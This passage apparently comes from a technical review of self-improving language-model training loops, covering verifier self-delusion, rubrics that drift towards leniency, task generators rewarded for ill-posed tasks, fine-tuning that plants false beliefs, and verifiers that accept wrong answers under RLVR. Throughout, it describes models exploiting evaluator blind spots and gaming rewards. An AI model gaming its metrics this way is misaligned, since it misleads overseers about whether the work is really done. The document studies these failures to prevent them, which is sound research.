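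This reward measures only whether the verifier is consistent. A verifier that labels every answer correct always matches its own majority, so it gets the full reward, as does one that labels every answer incorrect or one that is always right. The reward therefore doesn't itself favor leniency, but it reinforces any bias the verifier already has. If the verifier passes a particular wrong answer 70% of the time, the majority of eight judgments will be "pass" about 81% of the time, and training will then reward the judgments that passed the answer. This makes the verifier even more likely to pass it next time.

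In exploratory runs, Yang and colleagues found that such errors accumulated until the verifier labelled all outputs correct, which they call "verifier self-delusion". The verifier probably drifted towards acceptance because the responder was learning at the same time. Training rewards the responder for any answer the verifier passes, so more and more of its wrong answers are ones the verifier already tends to accept.

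Their remedy uses a simple rule that searches the response for the exact text of the reference answer. The rule misses correct paraphrases, but it works well for questions with short, definite answers. The loop now trains the verifier on a set of eight judgments only if the majority agrees with the rule. On questions the rule can check, passing a wrong answer no longer earns a reward. They hope that better judgment on these questions carries over to the ones the rule can't check.

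The method's effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over long-document benchmarks, was as follows.

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 38.2 |
| Rule only, no verifier | 44.0 |
| Verifier trained on its own majority, no consistency check | 45.7 |
| Verifier used but never trained | 46.8 |
| Verifier trained with the consistency check | 47.2 |

Training the verifier on its own majority was 1.1 points worse than leaving it untrained. Adding the check turned that loss into a gain of 0.4 points, so most of the check's benefit came from preventing harm. Even without the check, the responder improved by 7.5 points over the untrained model, which suggests that the verifier had not collapsed completely in that run.

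An early version of the rule also rewarded fragments of the reference answer, so the responder could collect the reward with empty phrases such as "The answer is". Yang and colleagues fixed this by requiring the complete reference answer. But the questioner still writes the reference answers, so the rule checks the verifier against answers that may be wrong.

### Consistency between reports

A long research report has no reference answer to search for. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, used the similarity between reports instead. Their system, SCORE, trains one model as both solver and evaluator, with a separate reward for each role. The evaluator chooses which dimensions to score, such as coherence or the quality of citations, and gives each a weight. The solver then writes eight reports on the same question with this rubric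 in view. The reward for each report is

validity × (1 + the weighted sum of its scores on the chosen dimensions).

SCORE rewards the evaluator based on how similar the conclusions of the eight reports are. It measures similarity with TF-IDF, which compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. It then subtracts a running average of earlier values, so a rubric earns a positive reward only if it makes the conclusions more alike than usual.

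Zhu and colleagues present this as a measure of stability, not correctness. The highest possible reward would go to a rubric that led all eight reports to the same wrong conclusion in the same words. A rubric that requires careful research may earn less, because the reports may draw on different sources and word their conclusions differently.

Zhu and colleagues showed this in an ablation (a test that disables one part of a system), in which they froze the solver and continued to train the evaluator. The share of valid citations in the reports fell sharply. According to their analysis, the evaluator had learned to write superficial rubrics that produced similar text, and to avoid behaviour that varies a lot between reports, such as citing outside sources. Since the solver was no longer training, the decline must have come from the metric. This leniency is subtler than passing everything,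 because the metric no longer requires the difficult part of the work.

In the full system, GPT-5.2 revises the constraints on the evaluator every five training steps and can make particular dimensions compulsory. SCORE also sets a report's reward to zero if the evaluator did too little searching to verify it. Citations improved with these limits. The table gives results on DeepResearchBench, a benchmark of research reports, for two models running inside an agent called gpt-researcher.

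| Model | Overall score, before | Overall score, after | Valid citations, before | Valid citations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0 | 35.9 | 36% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9 | 33.9 | 38% | 52% |

But the training was fragile. With three reports per question instead of eight, rewards hardly improved. With ten, the model collapsed, and the variety of its outputs dropped suddenly. More training data, which usually delays collapse, brought it on sooner. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the solver having more chances to find and exploit the evaluator's blind spots. They used only 255 questions for Qwen and 2,380 for Llama, and they advise strict early stopping.

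That explanation is plausible, but leniency may not fully explain the failure. In the larger runs, the training reward rose and then fell, whereas an evaluator that passed everything would have kept it high. The solver's outputs also lost variety early in these runs, so the training procedure, rather than the metric, may have caused part of the failure.

### The solver's current score

The same problem can occur when no weights change. *DecoEvo* (Chen, Song et al., 2026) studies a loop that edits two written skills while the model stays frozen. The solver uses one skill to approach its tasks, and a rubric generator uses the other to write a rubric for each question. An obvious selection rule keeps any edit that raises the solver's score. This makes sense for the solver's skill, but for the rubric generator's skill it amounts to rewarding agreement with the solver, measured in partial marks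 instead of pass or fail.

Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria and the solver's answer meets three, for a score of 0.6. The score rises to 1.0 if the solver learns to meet the other two or if the rubric generator drops them. The score alone doesn't show which happened.

DecoEvo therefore decouples the two decisions. It accepts an edit to the solver's skill only if the score rises on validation questions under the same rubrics as before. When it considers an edit to the rubric generator, it ignores the solver's average score and relies on two audits:

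1. In the structural audit, the model reads a question and its rubric, but no answers, and rates how well the rubric covers what the task requires.
2. In the near-tie audit, the model reads two answers to which the current rubric gives almost the same score. It picks the better one before it sees the rubric or the scores, and then explains what the rubric missed. The edited generator gets credit if its new rubric scores the preferred answer higher by a set margin.

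DecoEvo accepts the edit if at least one audit improves by a set margin and the other worsens by no more than a small tolerance. It runs this test on questions that were not used to write the edit. A generator that simply drops the difficult criteria should gain nothing, and its coverage rating should fall.

To isolate the effect of the acceptance rule, Chen and colleagues built a second version of the loop that proposed edits the same way but accepted rubric edits according to the solver's score. They optimised on three benchmarks of open-ended work and tested on those and two others. The official graders, which neither version could use, gave these average scores over five runs.

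| Method | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 61.2 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| Solver skill only, fixed rubric generator | 61.7 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| Both skills, rubric edits accepted by solver's score | 60.2 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| Both skills, rubric edits accepted by audits (DecoEvo) | 64.8 | 62.1 | 65.0 |

Accepting rubric edits based on the solver's score gave worse results than leaving the rubric generator unchanged in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. In seven, it was worse than no optimisation at all. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, this version's official score peaked during training and then declined, while the internal score that the loop relied on was still 89.1 out of 100 at the end. The divergence between the two scores matters more than the 89.1 itself, because a changing rubric has no fixed scale.

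The content of the rubrics points to the same cause. Chen and colleagues counted how many of HealthBench's official criteria appeared in the generated rubrics. The fixed generator covered 37.8% of them, the one selected by the solver's score covered 32.1%, and DecoEvo's covered 51.4%. The generator selected by the solver's score had lost requirements that the fixed one included, as one would expect if the loop favoured easier rubrics.

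Better rubrics explain only part of DecoEvo's advantage. On HealthBench with GPT-4o, it scored 3.6 points more than the version with a fixed rubric generator. When Chen and colleagues kept the generator fixed and gave the audit findings directly to the solver, they recovered 2.0 of those points, so the solver evidently benefits from the extra feedback even if the metric never changes. Removing the step that tests edits on separate questions lowered the score by 2.9 points, more than removing either audit.

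The same model still serves as solver, rubric generator, judge and auditor, so the auditor may miss the same faults that the judge misses.

### Telling better answers from worse ones

The near-tie audit gives the metric credit for separating a better answer from a worse one. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, build the whole reward around this idea. Their rubric generator writes criteria for a question, and a small frozen judge uses them to score two answers, one of which the loop has marked as preferred. The generator's reward is

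0.7 × (score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer) + 0.3 × format,

where format is 1 if the judge can parse the rubric and 0 otherwise. A rubric that gives every answer full marks produces a difference of zero, so passing everything no longer pays. An earlier version, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, used a simpler reward of 1 if the rubric led the judge to rank the pair correctly and 0 if it didn't.

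If a metric gives only pass (1) or fail (0), and each pair contains one good and one bad output, the preferred (good) output passes with probability equal to the metric's sensitivity. The bad output passes with probability 1 − specificity. The expected difference between their scores is therefore sensitivity − (1 − specificity), which is Youden's index.

Some loops reward a metric for giving outputs different scores, without specifying which output should score higher. Ding and colleagues reward their rubric generator partly for the standard deviation of the scores. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) uses the variance of the pass-or-fail verdicts on each criterion, and notes that such an objective "can also reward superficial splits". The table compares these rewards for ten solutions, six of them correct. The last column shows a metric that passes half of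 the solutions for a reason unrelated to quality, such as whether they contain a numbered list.

| Reward for the metric | Passes everything | Perfectly accurate | Passes an arbitrary half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the solver | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Agreement with its own majority, if its verdicts never vary | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Variance of its verdicts | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Score difference on correctly labelled pairs | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

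Rewarding variance rules out a metric that passes everything, but it gives the arbitrary split a slightly higher reward than the accurate verdicts. Both methods therefore add a second reward to indicate which answers should score higher. Ding and colleagues use the prepared rubric from earlier, and DynamicRubric tests whether its rubrics give higher scores to the preferred answers in a separate set.

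### When the pairs come from the solver

Only the score difference picks out the accurate metric in this comparison, and it does so because the pairs have correct labels. Li and colleagues use no human labels. They build the pairs from the solver's own outputs in three ways:

- **By time.** The solver's current answer counts as better than one it gave 20 to 100 training steps earlier.
- **By question.** The model guesses which question an answer was responding to, then answers its own guess. The original answer counts as better.
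- **By rubric.** An answer that the model wrote with a rubric in view counts as better than one it wrote without.

Labelling by time assumes that the solver is improving, which is what the metric is supposed to measure. Occasional labelling mistakes weaken the reward, but it still favours an accurate metric. For example, if the labels are right for 60% of pairs and reversed for 20%, and the answers in the remaining 20% are equally good, the expected difference is 0.4 times Youden's index.

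Systematic mistakes are more serious. Suppose the solver in the report-writing example disguises more copied passages in its later reports than in its earlier ones, and the loop labels the later reports as better. A rubric can then earn a high reward with criteria that disguised copies meet and honest analysis doesn't. Those criteria train the solver to copy more, and the next set of pairs contains the same mistake. The resulting metric is gameable rather than degenerate, because it may still reject many outputs, but it rejects the wrong ones.

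Labelling by rubric is circular in a similar way. An answer written to satisfy a rubric will usually satisfy it better than one written without it, even if the rubric requires something pointless. If the generator regularly writes rubrics that require a certain phrase, these pairs of answers will make that requirement look useful.

Using one model to write the rubrics and solve the problems, as Li and colleagues do in their main experiment, is also risky. As training went on, the rubrics increasingly contained the expected answer. For one mathematics problem, the rubric put 80% of the weight on a criterion that named the correct value. Across 100 test prompts, the share of criteria with a specific expected value rose from 6.9% before training to 19.3%. Such criteria make judging easy for a small model, which only has to look for the value. But if the model makes the same mistake when writing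 the rubric and solving the problem, the judge will pass the wrong answer.

The method still worked on standard benchmarks. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, and it averaged 69.3% across twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% when trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1 and 67.5% with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B. A loop whose metric had collapsed would be unlikely to produce that result. The source of the pairs made little difference. Labelling by time gave the 69.3%, each of the other two methods alone gave 68.6%, and all three together gave 67.8%.

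However, these averages are weak evidence about open-ended work, where a loop most needs its own metric. One coding benchmark, HumanEval+, accounts for about nine-tenths of the co-evolved model's lead over the model trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics. On AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended writing, the co-evolved model scored 42.2%, below the models trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1 (45.5%) and the untrained Qwen (45.9%).

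Li and colleagues also measured how often the rubrics ranked two research reports in the same order as criteria written by experts, where chance is 50%. The co-evolved rubrics agreed with the expert criteria on 58.4% of pairs for health questions and 59.3% for scholarly ones, compared with 52.5% and 51.0% for GPT-4.1's rubrics. The co-evolved rubrics still disagreed with the expert criteria on about two pairs in five, though the judge that applied them had only 1.7 billion parameters, which probably lowered agreement for both sets of rubrics.

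## How do generated tasks and answer keys go wrong?

A metric that compares answers with a key is unreliable if the key contains errors. In many co-evolved loops, one model writes the tasks, the keys and the answers, so the same mistake can appear in all three. The task generator also has its own reward, which it can earn with tasks that have no right answer.

### The reward for medium difficulty

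A solver learns little from tasks that it always or never solves, so loops often reward the task generator for tasks of medium difficulty. If v is the solver's success rate, meaning the share of its attempts that match the key, the usual reward is

1 − 2|v − 0.5|.

The reward is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. But v only measures agreement with the key. Suppose the generator writes a yes-or-no question that omits a necessary fact and sets "yes" as the key. A solver that guesses will match the key half the time, so the task earns 1. A sound task that the solver gets right 90% of the time earns only 0.2. *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) warns that using this reward alone invites reward hacking, because the generator can create artificial difficulty with ill-posed or unsolvable tasks.

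Their system gives the generator a library of skills. Each skill describes one kind of task and includes rules, examples and executable checks. The system also adds a quality filter, which sets the reward to zero unless a task passes three checks:

1. The task has the required format.
2. The skill's executable checks find no fault in the task's key or tests.
3. The solver attempts the task ten times, and its majority answer matches the key.

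Some tasks come from open-ended generation without a skill, and these skip the skill's checks.

The majority check reduces the reward from guessing but doesn't eliminate it. On the yes-or-no question, at least six of ten random guesses match the key about 38% of the time. Without the check, the expected reward is about 0.75 rather than 1, because ten guesses usually split unevenly. With the check, it falls to about 0.25. Unless another check rejects the question, its expected reward is still higher than the sound task's.

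The majority check can also favour wrong keys. Suppose the solver gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time. A task with the correct key will usually fail the check, while a task with that wrong answer as its key will usually pass, and it receives 0.6 if seven of the ten attempts match. For logic puzzles, Huang and colleagues use a deterministic checker instead of the ten attempts.

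The table shows average scores on tool-calling benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Self-play without skills | Skill Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.2 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 57.2 | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 22.2 | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Both versions of self-play filter their tasks, so the difference in their results mainly shows the value of the skills. Ministral-3-8B gained almost nothing without skills because it could not write valid tasks by itself.

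### Drift towards trivial or unsolvable tasks

The generator also has to write harder tasks as the solver improves, because a task the solver gets right half the time may become trivial after more training. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B, the solver's success rate on accepted tasks drifted to 0.70 when the tasks were written without skills, but stayed near 0.57 when they were written with skills. Scoring the generator's tasks with a frozen copy of the starting solver lowered the final score by 3.0 points, because the tasks' difficulty was then matched to an outdated solver.

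*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many self-play loops collapse because the generator drifts towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. It reports that the generator in one system, Absolute Zero, tended to write programs that return their input unchanged, and that performance in two others, R-Zero and Dr. Zero, peaked early and then declined.

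They propose measuring how much a model can learn from the generated data. Their estimate adds up, over all the tokens in the training data,

loss before training on the token − loss after training is complete.

Trivial data have a low loss from the start, so the model has little to learn from them. Random data have a high loss that stays high unless the model memorises them. Useful data have a loss that starts high and drops as the model learns a pattern.

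In a small self-play experiment on coding tasks, this estimate fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of rising. That fits the argument, but it doesn't show whether the tasks had become trivial, unsolvable or repetitive. The measure is new, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that not everything a model can learn from the data is useful for the task. The programs that return their input are more direct evidence, at least of drift towards trivial tasks.

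### Keys that repeat the model's mistakes

A task of the right difficulty can still have a wrong answer key. Suppose a model takes "at most 5" to mean "less than 5". It writes a question about how many numbers in a list are at most 5, and a program that counts the numbers below 5. The loop runs the program and stores its output as the key. Running the program doesn't check whether the code matches the question, so the key contains the misreading. A solver that misreads the phrase the same way matches the key, and the loop rewards it. If errors in the keys and answers were independent, a wrong answer would rarely match a wrong key.

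Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured a similar effect in software tests. Five models each wrote ten solutions to every problem in three Python problem sets. For each problem, they kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests, excluding any that failed more than half. Each model then wrote new tests. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on the correct one.

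The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation with only the task description. The difference ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both rates are low partly because the study used faults chosen to be hard to detect.

When models see the code, they seem to rely on it to decide what the correct output is. Neither the number of tests nor the share of the code they run explains the difference in fault detection. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests when it saw the code and had to check its own work, but it detected fewer faults than when it saw only the description. In a related comparison, adding the description to the code improved detection by just 1.9 points over the code alone.

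### Can self-play correct a misreading?

In a training loop, a copied mistake becomes part of the training signal. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) studied this in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, to predict the output of code. They cite the 14% and 25% figures and describe the 25% as the result for independently written tests, although in the original study the same model wrote the code and the tests. Their own experiment uses an answer key from a model that doesn't share the mistake.

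Each round of the loop works as follows:

1. The model responds to 3,000 requests for tasks. Some ask for a short program, others for a one-sentence specification with a program that implements it.
2. The loop assigns each task a key.
3. The same model attempts each task eight times. If the task has a specification, the solver sees that and the function call, but not the program.
4. The loop keeps only tasks on which between one and seven of the eight answers match the key. This range is called the pass band.
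5. The model trains on up to two matching solutions per task, then begins the next round.

Chauhan and colleagues tracked four mistakes. The model already made two of them, which concern how Python rounds halves and divides negative numbers. They planted the other two by fine-tuning the model to read "at most n" as "less than n" and to count from zero when asked for "the k-th smallest" item. The model made these planted mistakes in 92% and 100% of its answers to test questions after strong planting, and in 75% and 99% after weak planting.

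For the planted mistakes, one version of the loop took its answer key from the model's own program. Another took it from a program written for the same specification by the model from before the mistakes were planted, which did not misread "at most". A control version left out tasks on both topics. The table shows how often, after three rounds, the model correctly read "at most" on lists that contain the limit.

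| Run | Before training | Key from own program | Control | Key from unplanted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first seed | 3% | 0% | 2% | 58% |
| Strong planting, second seed | 3% | 1% | 2% | 28% |
| Weak planting, first seed | 5% | 2% | 4% | 23% |
| Weak planting, second seed | 5% | 3% | 4% | 29% |

The model's own programs could not correct the misreading because the answer key contained it in all 1,302 tasks that Chauhan and colleagues audited. They acknowledge that this was nearly guaranteed, since they had trained the model to write such programs. Answer keys from the model without the planted misreading helped in all four runs, and accuracy reached 88% in the run that continued for six rounds.

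That is the best case, because they chose a key writer they knew was free of the mistake. A developer who doesn't know what the model gets wrong can't do this. Even the model with no planted mistake sometimes counted from zero when asked for the k-th smallest item, which made its key wrong on 5% to 34% of those tasks.

### Correct keys that never reach training

A correct key has no direct effect if the loop discards the task. If the solver gives the correct answer with probability q on each attempt, the chance that a correctly keyed task falls within the pass band is

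1 − (1 − q)⁸ − q⁸.

For q = 0.001, this is 0.8%. Chauhan and colleagues saw the same thing with "the k-th smallest". In one run, the unplanted model's key was correct on 395 of 428 tasks in the first round, but only one task on this topic reached training. After six rounds, the model still made the mistake 96% of the time. The "at most" misreading was slightly less persistent, and in the same run the number of corrective tasks per round grew from 9 to 38, 76 and then 114.

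The usual reward for the task generator has the same weakness. A task that the solver never gets right receives no reward, so training does not encourage the generator to write tasks that could correct the solver's most consistent mistakes. In one later run, however, the rate of the "k-th smallest" mistake still fell to 61%, for reasons that Chauhan and colleagues could not identify.

The natural mistakes were easier to correct. Python rounds an exact half to the nearest even number, so 54.5 becomes 54, but the untrained model usually gave 55. It also often rounded towards zero when dividing negative numbers, whereas Python rounds down. These mistakes are about what code does, so running the program gives a correct answer key. The table shows how often the model made each mistake after three rounds, for two seeds.

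| Key | Rounding mistake | Division mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61%, 62% | 41%, 42% |
| Program's actual output | 4%, 4% | 10%, 6% |
| Model's stated output, kept only if the program agrees | 16%, 19% | 5%, 17% |
| Model's stated output, unchecked | 67%, 42% | 36%, 23% |
| Control, no tasks that expose the mistakes | 37%, 56% | 33%, 39% |

### Corrections that create new mistakes

As the model stopped misreading "at most", it began to overcount on lists that didn't contain the limit itself. Asked how many prices are at most 16, it would sometimes count a 17 if the list had no 16. In the run that reached 88% accuracy, the share of answers that were too high on such lists rose from 7% to 46%. The model's single most likely answer was correct on 37 of 50 of these questions before training and on 23 afterward. A test that used only lists containing the limit would have shown almost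 complete success.

The training tasks could not exclude this new rule. Of 10,924 "at most" tasks in the runs with the unplanted model's key, only four used a list without the limit. When the limit is in the list, counting up to the nearest value at or above it gives the right answer. The loop also selected solutions by their final answer alone. Of the training solutions that Chauhan and colleagues could check, 11% listed a value above the limit in their reasoning but still reached the right number.

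The other corrections had less consistent side effects. For example, the remainder of −90 divided by 9 is 0, but the trained model often answered 9. With keys checked by execution, it answered such questions with the divisor 29% to 38% of the time, compared with 10% before training. The control model developed the same error to some extent in one seed, so the corrective tasks can't be the only cause.

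Chauhan and colleagues then asked the generator for lists without the limit. The planted model produced none in 2,061 tasks. Instead, it often wrote the request into the specification, for example stating that "the cap value itself does not count". This changes the correct answer to the one the misreading would give, so even a key written by another model matches the mistake. The unplanted model also did this in many tasks, although 27% of its lists left out the limit.

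As a result, these runs never tested whether the missing cases would prevent the new mistake. The study is also small, with one four-billion-parameter model and two seeds. The planting examples always included the limit in the list, which probably explains why the planted generator never left it out, but not why both generators rewrote the specification.

### How good are generated verifiers?

Many tasks have more than one correct solution, so instead of a single key the loop needs a verifier, a program that passes or rejects any solution. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 19 models write verifiers when given a task's instructions and environment but no reference solution. The benchmark has 222 tasks, which involve calling tools, changing the state of an application or repairing code. Its 4,993 hidden test cases consist of 1,566 valid solutions, many of which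 differ from the reference solution, and 3,427 invalid ones, some of which are attempts to exploit gaps in the checks.

Yin and colleagues audited the original benchmarks' verifiers before using them as a reference. They compared every verdict with the intended label, repeated the runs, and confirmed that the test cases would expose a verifier that accepted everything, rejected everything, or accepted only the reference solution. They also removed individual checks from each verifier to see whether the test cases would reveal the change. The audit eliminated 45 of the original 267 tasks, including 35 on which the benchmark's own software counted skipped tests as passes.

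The table shows five of the 19 models. The score is 100 times Youden's index, so a constant verdict scores zero.

| Model | Good solutions passed | Bad solutions rejected | Attacks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% | 52.9 |
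| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% | 10.6 |

These verifiers are mostly too strict, whereas language-model judges are often too lenient. All 19 models rejected bad solutions more reliably than they passed good ones. In the records of nine models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, good or bad. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6-astra, about a third of the verifiers rejected everything.

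These degenerate verifiers also inflate average specificity. If a third of verifiers reject everything and the rest reject 92% of bad solutions, the average is about 95%. In a training loop, a verifier that rejects everything mostly wastes its task, but the bad solutions that other verifiers pass could do more damage.

Yin and colleagues traced some of the false rejections to checks that the task didn't require. In a banking task, GPT-6-astra's verifier allowed only certain tools, left out a permitted read-only query, and rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tested its verifier before submitting it, but its sample solution never used that query and never passed. Of 16 faulty verifiers that Yin and colleagues examined, half had never accepted a complete solution in the model's own tests. For the other half, the model had tested only solutions that the unnecessary check happened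 to allow.

The harness around the model also affects the verifiers it writes. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had the same model, GLM-5.2, write verifiers in eight harnesses. They used kappa to measure the verifiers' agreement with the benchmarks' official verdicts, and counted a missing verdict as an error.

| Benchmark | Weakest general harness | Strongest general harness | Veritas |
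|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | −0.04 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | −0.20 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas, the paper's own harness, gives the model a description of the evidence the verifier will see when it runs, a library of rules that tasks often leave unstated, and nine principles for writing verifiers. One is to make each check as loose as possible while still telling good solutions from bad ones. Without these principles, kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25, well below the 0.56 of the general harness on which Veritas is built. With more information but no warning against excessive strictness, the model wrote more checks, and its verifiers rejected more good solutions.

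Some harnesses scored poorly because they often failed to deliver a working verifier. When it gave a verdict, a harness called pi had the best agreement on Terminal-Bench, with a kappa of 0.67. But it gave no verdict on 67 of 189 solutions, which reduced its overall kappa to 0.05. Veritas gave a verdict on all but seven, but passed only 45% of the reference solutions.

Veritas's advantage over the best general harness is small, and Zhang and colleagues ran most configurations only once. They also used the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks to design Veritas, so the other two benchmarks are a fairer test. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's own harness did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the two could be compared. Both studies found that generated verifiers are too strict, although the studies share three authors. Neither study used the verifiers to train a solver.

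### Can formal verification solve the problem?

A formal verifier can prove that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal et al., 2025) uses a verifier called Verus in a self-play loop. The generator writes a specification that states which inputs a function accepts and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the program and any hints the proof needs. Verus then tries to prove that the program meets the specification, and the loop trains the solver only on programs that pass.

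Any program that Verus accepts meets its specification. Verus can reject correct programs when it can't complete the proof, but the loop leaves those out of training. Wilf and colleagues trained a coding model with three billion parameters, starting from one set of problems, and tested it on two others. The table shows how often the model's first attempt passed.

| Training | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
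| Original problems only, verified solutions | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Original and generated problems, verified solutions | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Original and generated problems, unverified solutions | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The generated problems helped only when the loop verified the solutions. The tests use specifications that the loop can't change, so the improvement can't come from making the tests easier.

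But soundness doesn't guarantee that the specification describes the intended task. Wilf and colleagues illustrate their method with a sorting function whose specification requires only that the output be sorted, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Their specification for finding the largest number in a list is better, because it requires the result to be at least as large as every item and to appear in the list. Without the second condition, a program could always return the largest number the computer can represent. If a specification sets conditions that no input meets, any program satisfies it. And if the generator misreads "at most", Verus can prove that a wrong program meets the wrong specification.

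The loop checks specifications before using them, and only 47.7% of the unique ones pass. The check replaces the program with a placeholder that Verus accepts without proof, so it catches specifications that don't compile, but not ones that are trivial or impossible to satisfy. If the solver writes a program for the sorting task that returns an empty list, that program can pass and become training data.

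The results suggest that trivial specifications did not dominate in these runs. The training also encouraged them less than in some other loops, because Wilf and colleagues did not train the generator with a reward. They showed it examples labelled by difficulty and requested equal numbers at each level. A loop that rewarded the generator for the solver's successes would encourage trivial specifications, and every proof would still be valid. One partial safeguard is to test each specification on obviously wrong programs, such as one that always returns an empty list. Veritas similarly rewrites any verifier that accepts a task's starting state, in which no work has been done.

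## How does a working metric fail as the solver improves?

A metric that was accurate when training began can fail later even if nobody changes it. The pass rate may rise because the solver has become good enough to meet every criterion, in which case the metric no longer distinguishes between its outputs. It may also rise because the solver has learned to satisfy the criteria without the quality they stand for. Both can happen in the same run, and telling them apart requires the tests described in the next section, because the pass rate alone is not enough.

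### When every output meets the criteria

GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt, so it provides no training signal when they all get the same score. Chen and colleagues, whose method RACE skips groups of similar outputs, measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen3-8B as EvoLM does, alternating between fixed periods of solver training and rubric training, and tested the model on 100 prompts at five points.

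| Training step | Groups with identical scores | Rubrics in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32% | 70% |
| 400 | 27% | 87% |
| 600 | 27% | 99% |
| 800 | 29% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 82% |

By step 1,000, almost half of the groups gave no learning signal. The model's average on five benchmarks had barely moved since step 500, from 60.8 to 61.0. Between steps 800 and 1,000, the share of groups with identical scores rose by 15 percentage points, and the share of invalid rubrics rose by 13. If invalid rubrics lead to identical scores, then they, rather than better outputs, could explain most of that rise.

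RACE's training run included 32,653 groups of eight responses. In 24.5% of these groups, all eight responses got the same score. Every response scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of the tied groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. So the ties nearly always came from rubrics that every response satisfied.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, but 24.2% of groups were already tied around step 50, and 22.4% were tied around step 700. RACE's continued rubric revisions may have prevented a rise, but they don't explain the high scores at the start. Either the model already met most criteria before much training, or the judge, a frozen model with 1.7 billion parameters, was lenient.

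Near ties may do more harm than exact ones. Suppose seven responses score 0.90 and the eighth scores 0.92. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so the eighth response gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it had scored 0.9 and the others 0.1. The extra 0.02 may reflect only wording, but training reinforces the response as strongly as it would for a real difference in quality.

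RACE therefore also skips groups whose scores are very close. When Chen and colleagues trained the solver on every group, its average score on eight benchmarks fell from 73.0 to 70.8. Exact ties contribute almost nothing to an update, so near ties probably caused most of the drop.

How soon scores bunch together also depends on the scoring method. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored the same writing samples in several ways, before training and after 120 steps with fixed rubrics. A checklist gave identical scores in 18.8% of groups before training and 53.1% after. The share fell from 50.0% to 34.4% when a judge rated each criterion on a continuous scale.

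RACE switches to training the rubric writer when too many groups of responses have high, closely bunched scores. It takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from a group on which the rubric failed, and rewards new rubrics for separating them in the same order. But the old rubric determined that order. If it gave the worse response the higher score, a new rubric that corrects the mistake gets a negative reward. If the two responses were tied, a fixed rule decides the order. The method therefore restores differences between scores without checking that the better response scores higher. RACE still averaged 73.0 on the benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, so the order was presumably right often enough.

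A metric's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it works in training. Chen and colleagues also tested a reward model, Skywork-RM-V2, which scored 86.4% on RewardBench2, a test of whether a metric prefers the better response. RACE's rubrics scored 49.2%. Yet training on Skywork's scores produced the worst solver of the nine methods compared, with a benchmark average of 63.5.

### When the metric accepts more wrong answers

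Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, model what happens when a solver learns to satisfy a metric without doing the task. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) trains a model on the verdicts of an automatic check, or verifier. They assume that the verifier passes every correct answer but also accepts some wrong ones, which they call hacks even if the solver made an honest mistake. The average reward is then

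reward = share of correct answers + share of accepted errors.

Both kinds of answer earn the same reward, so the total can rise while correct answers become rarer. For example:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 45% |
| Accepted errors | 5% | 30% |
| Rejected errors | 45% | 25% |
| Reward | 55% | 75% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 9% | 40% |
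| Specificity of the verifier | 90% | 45% |

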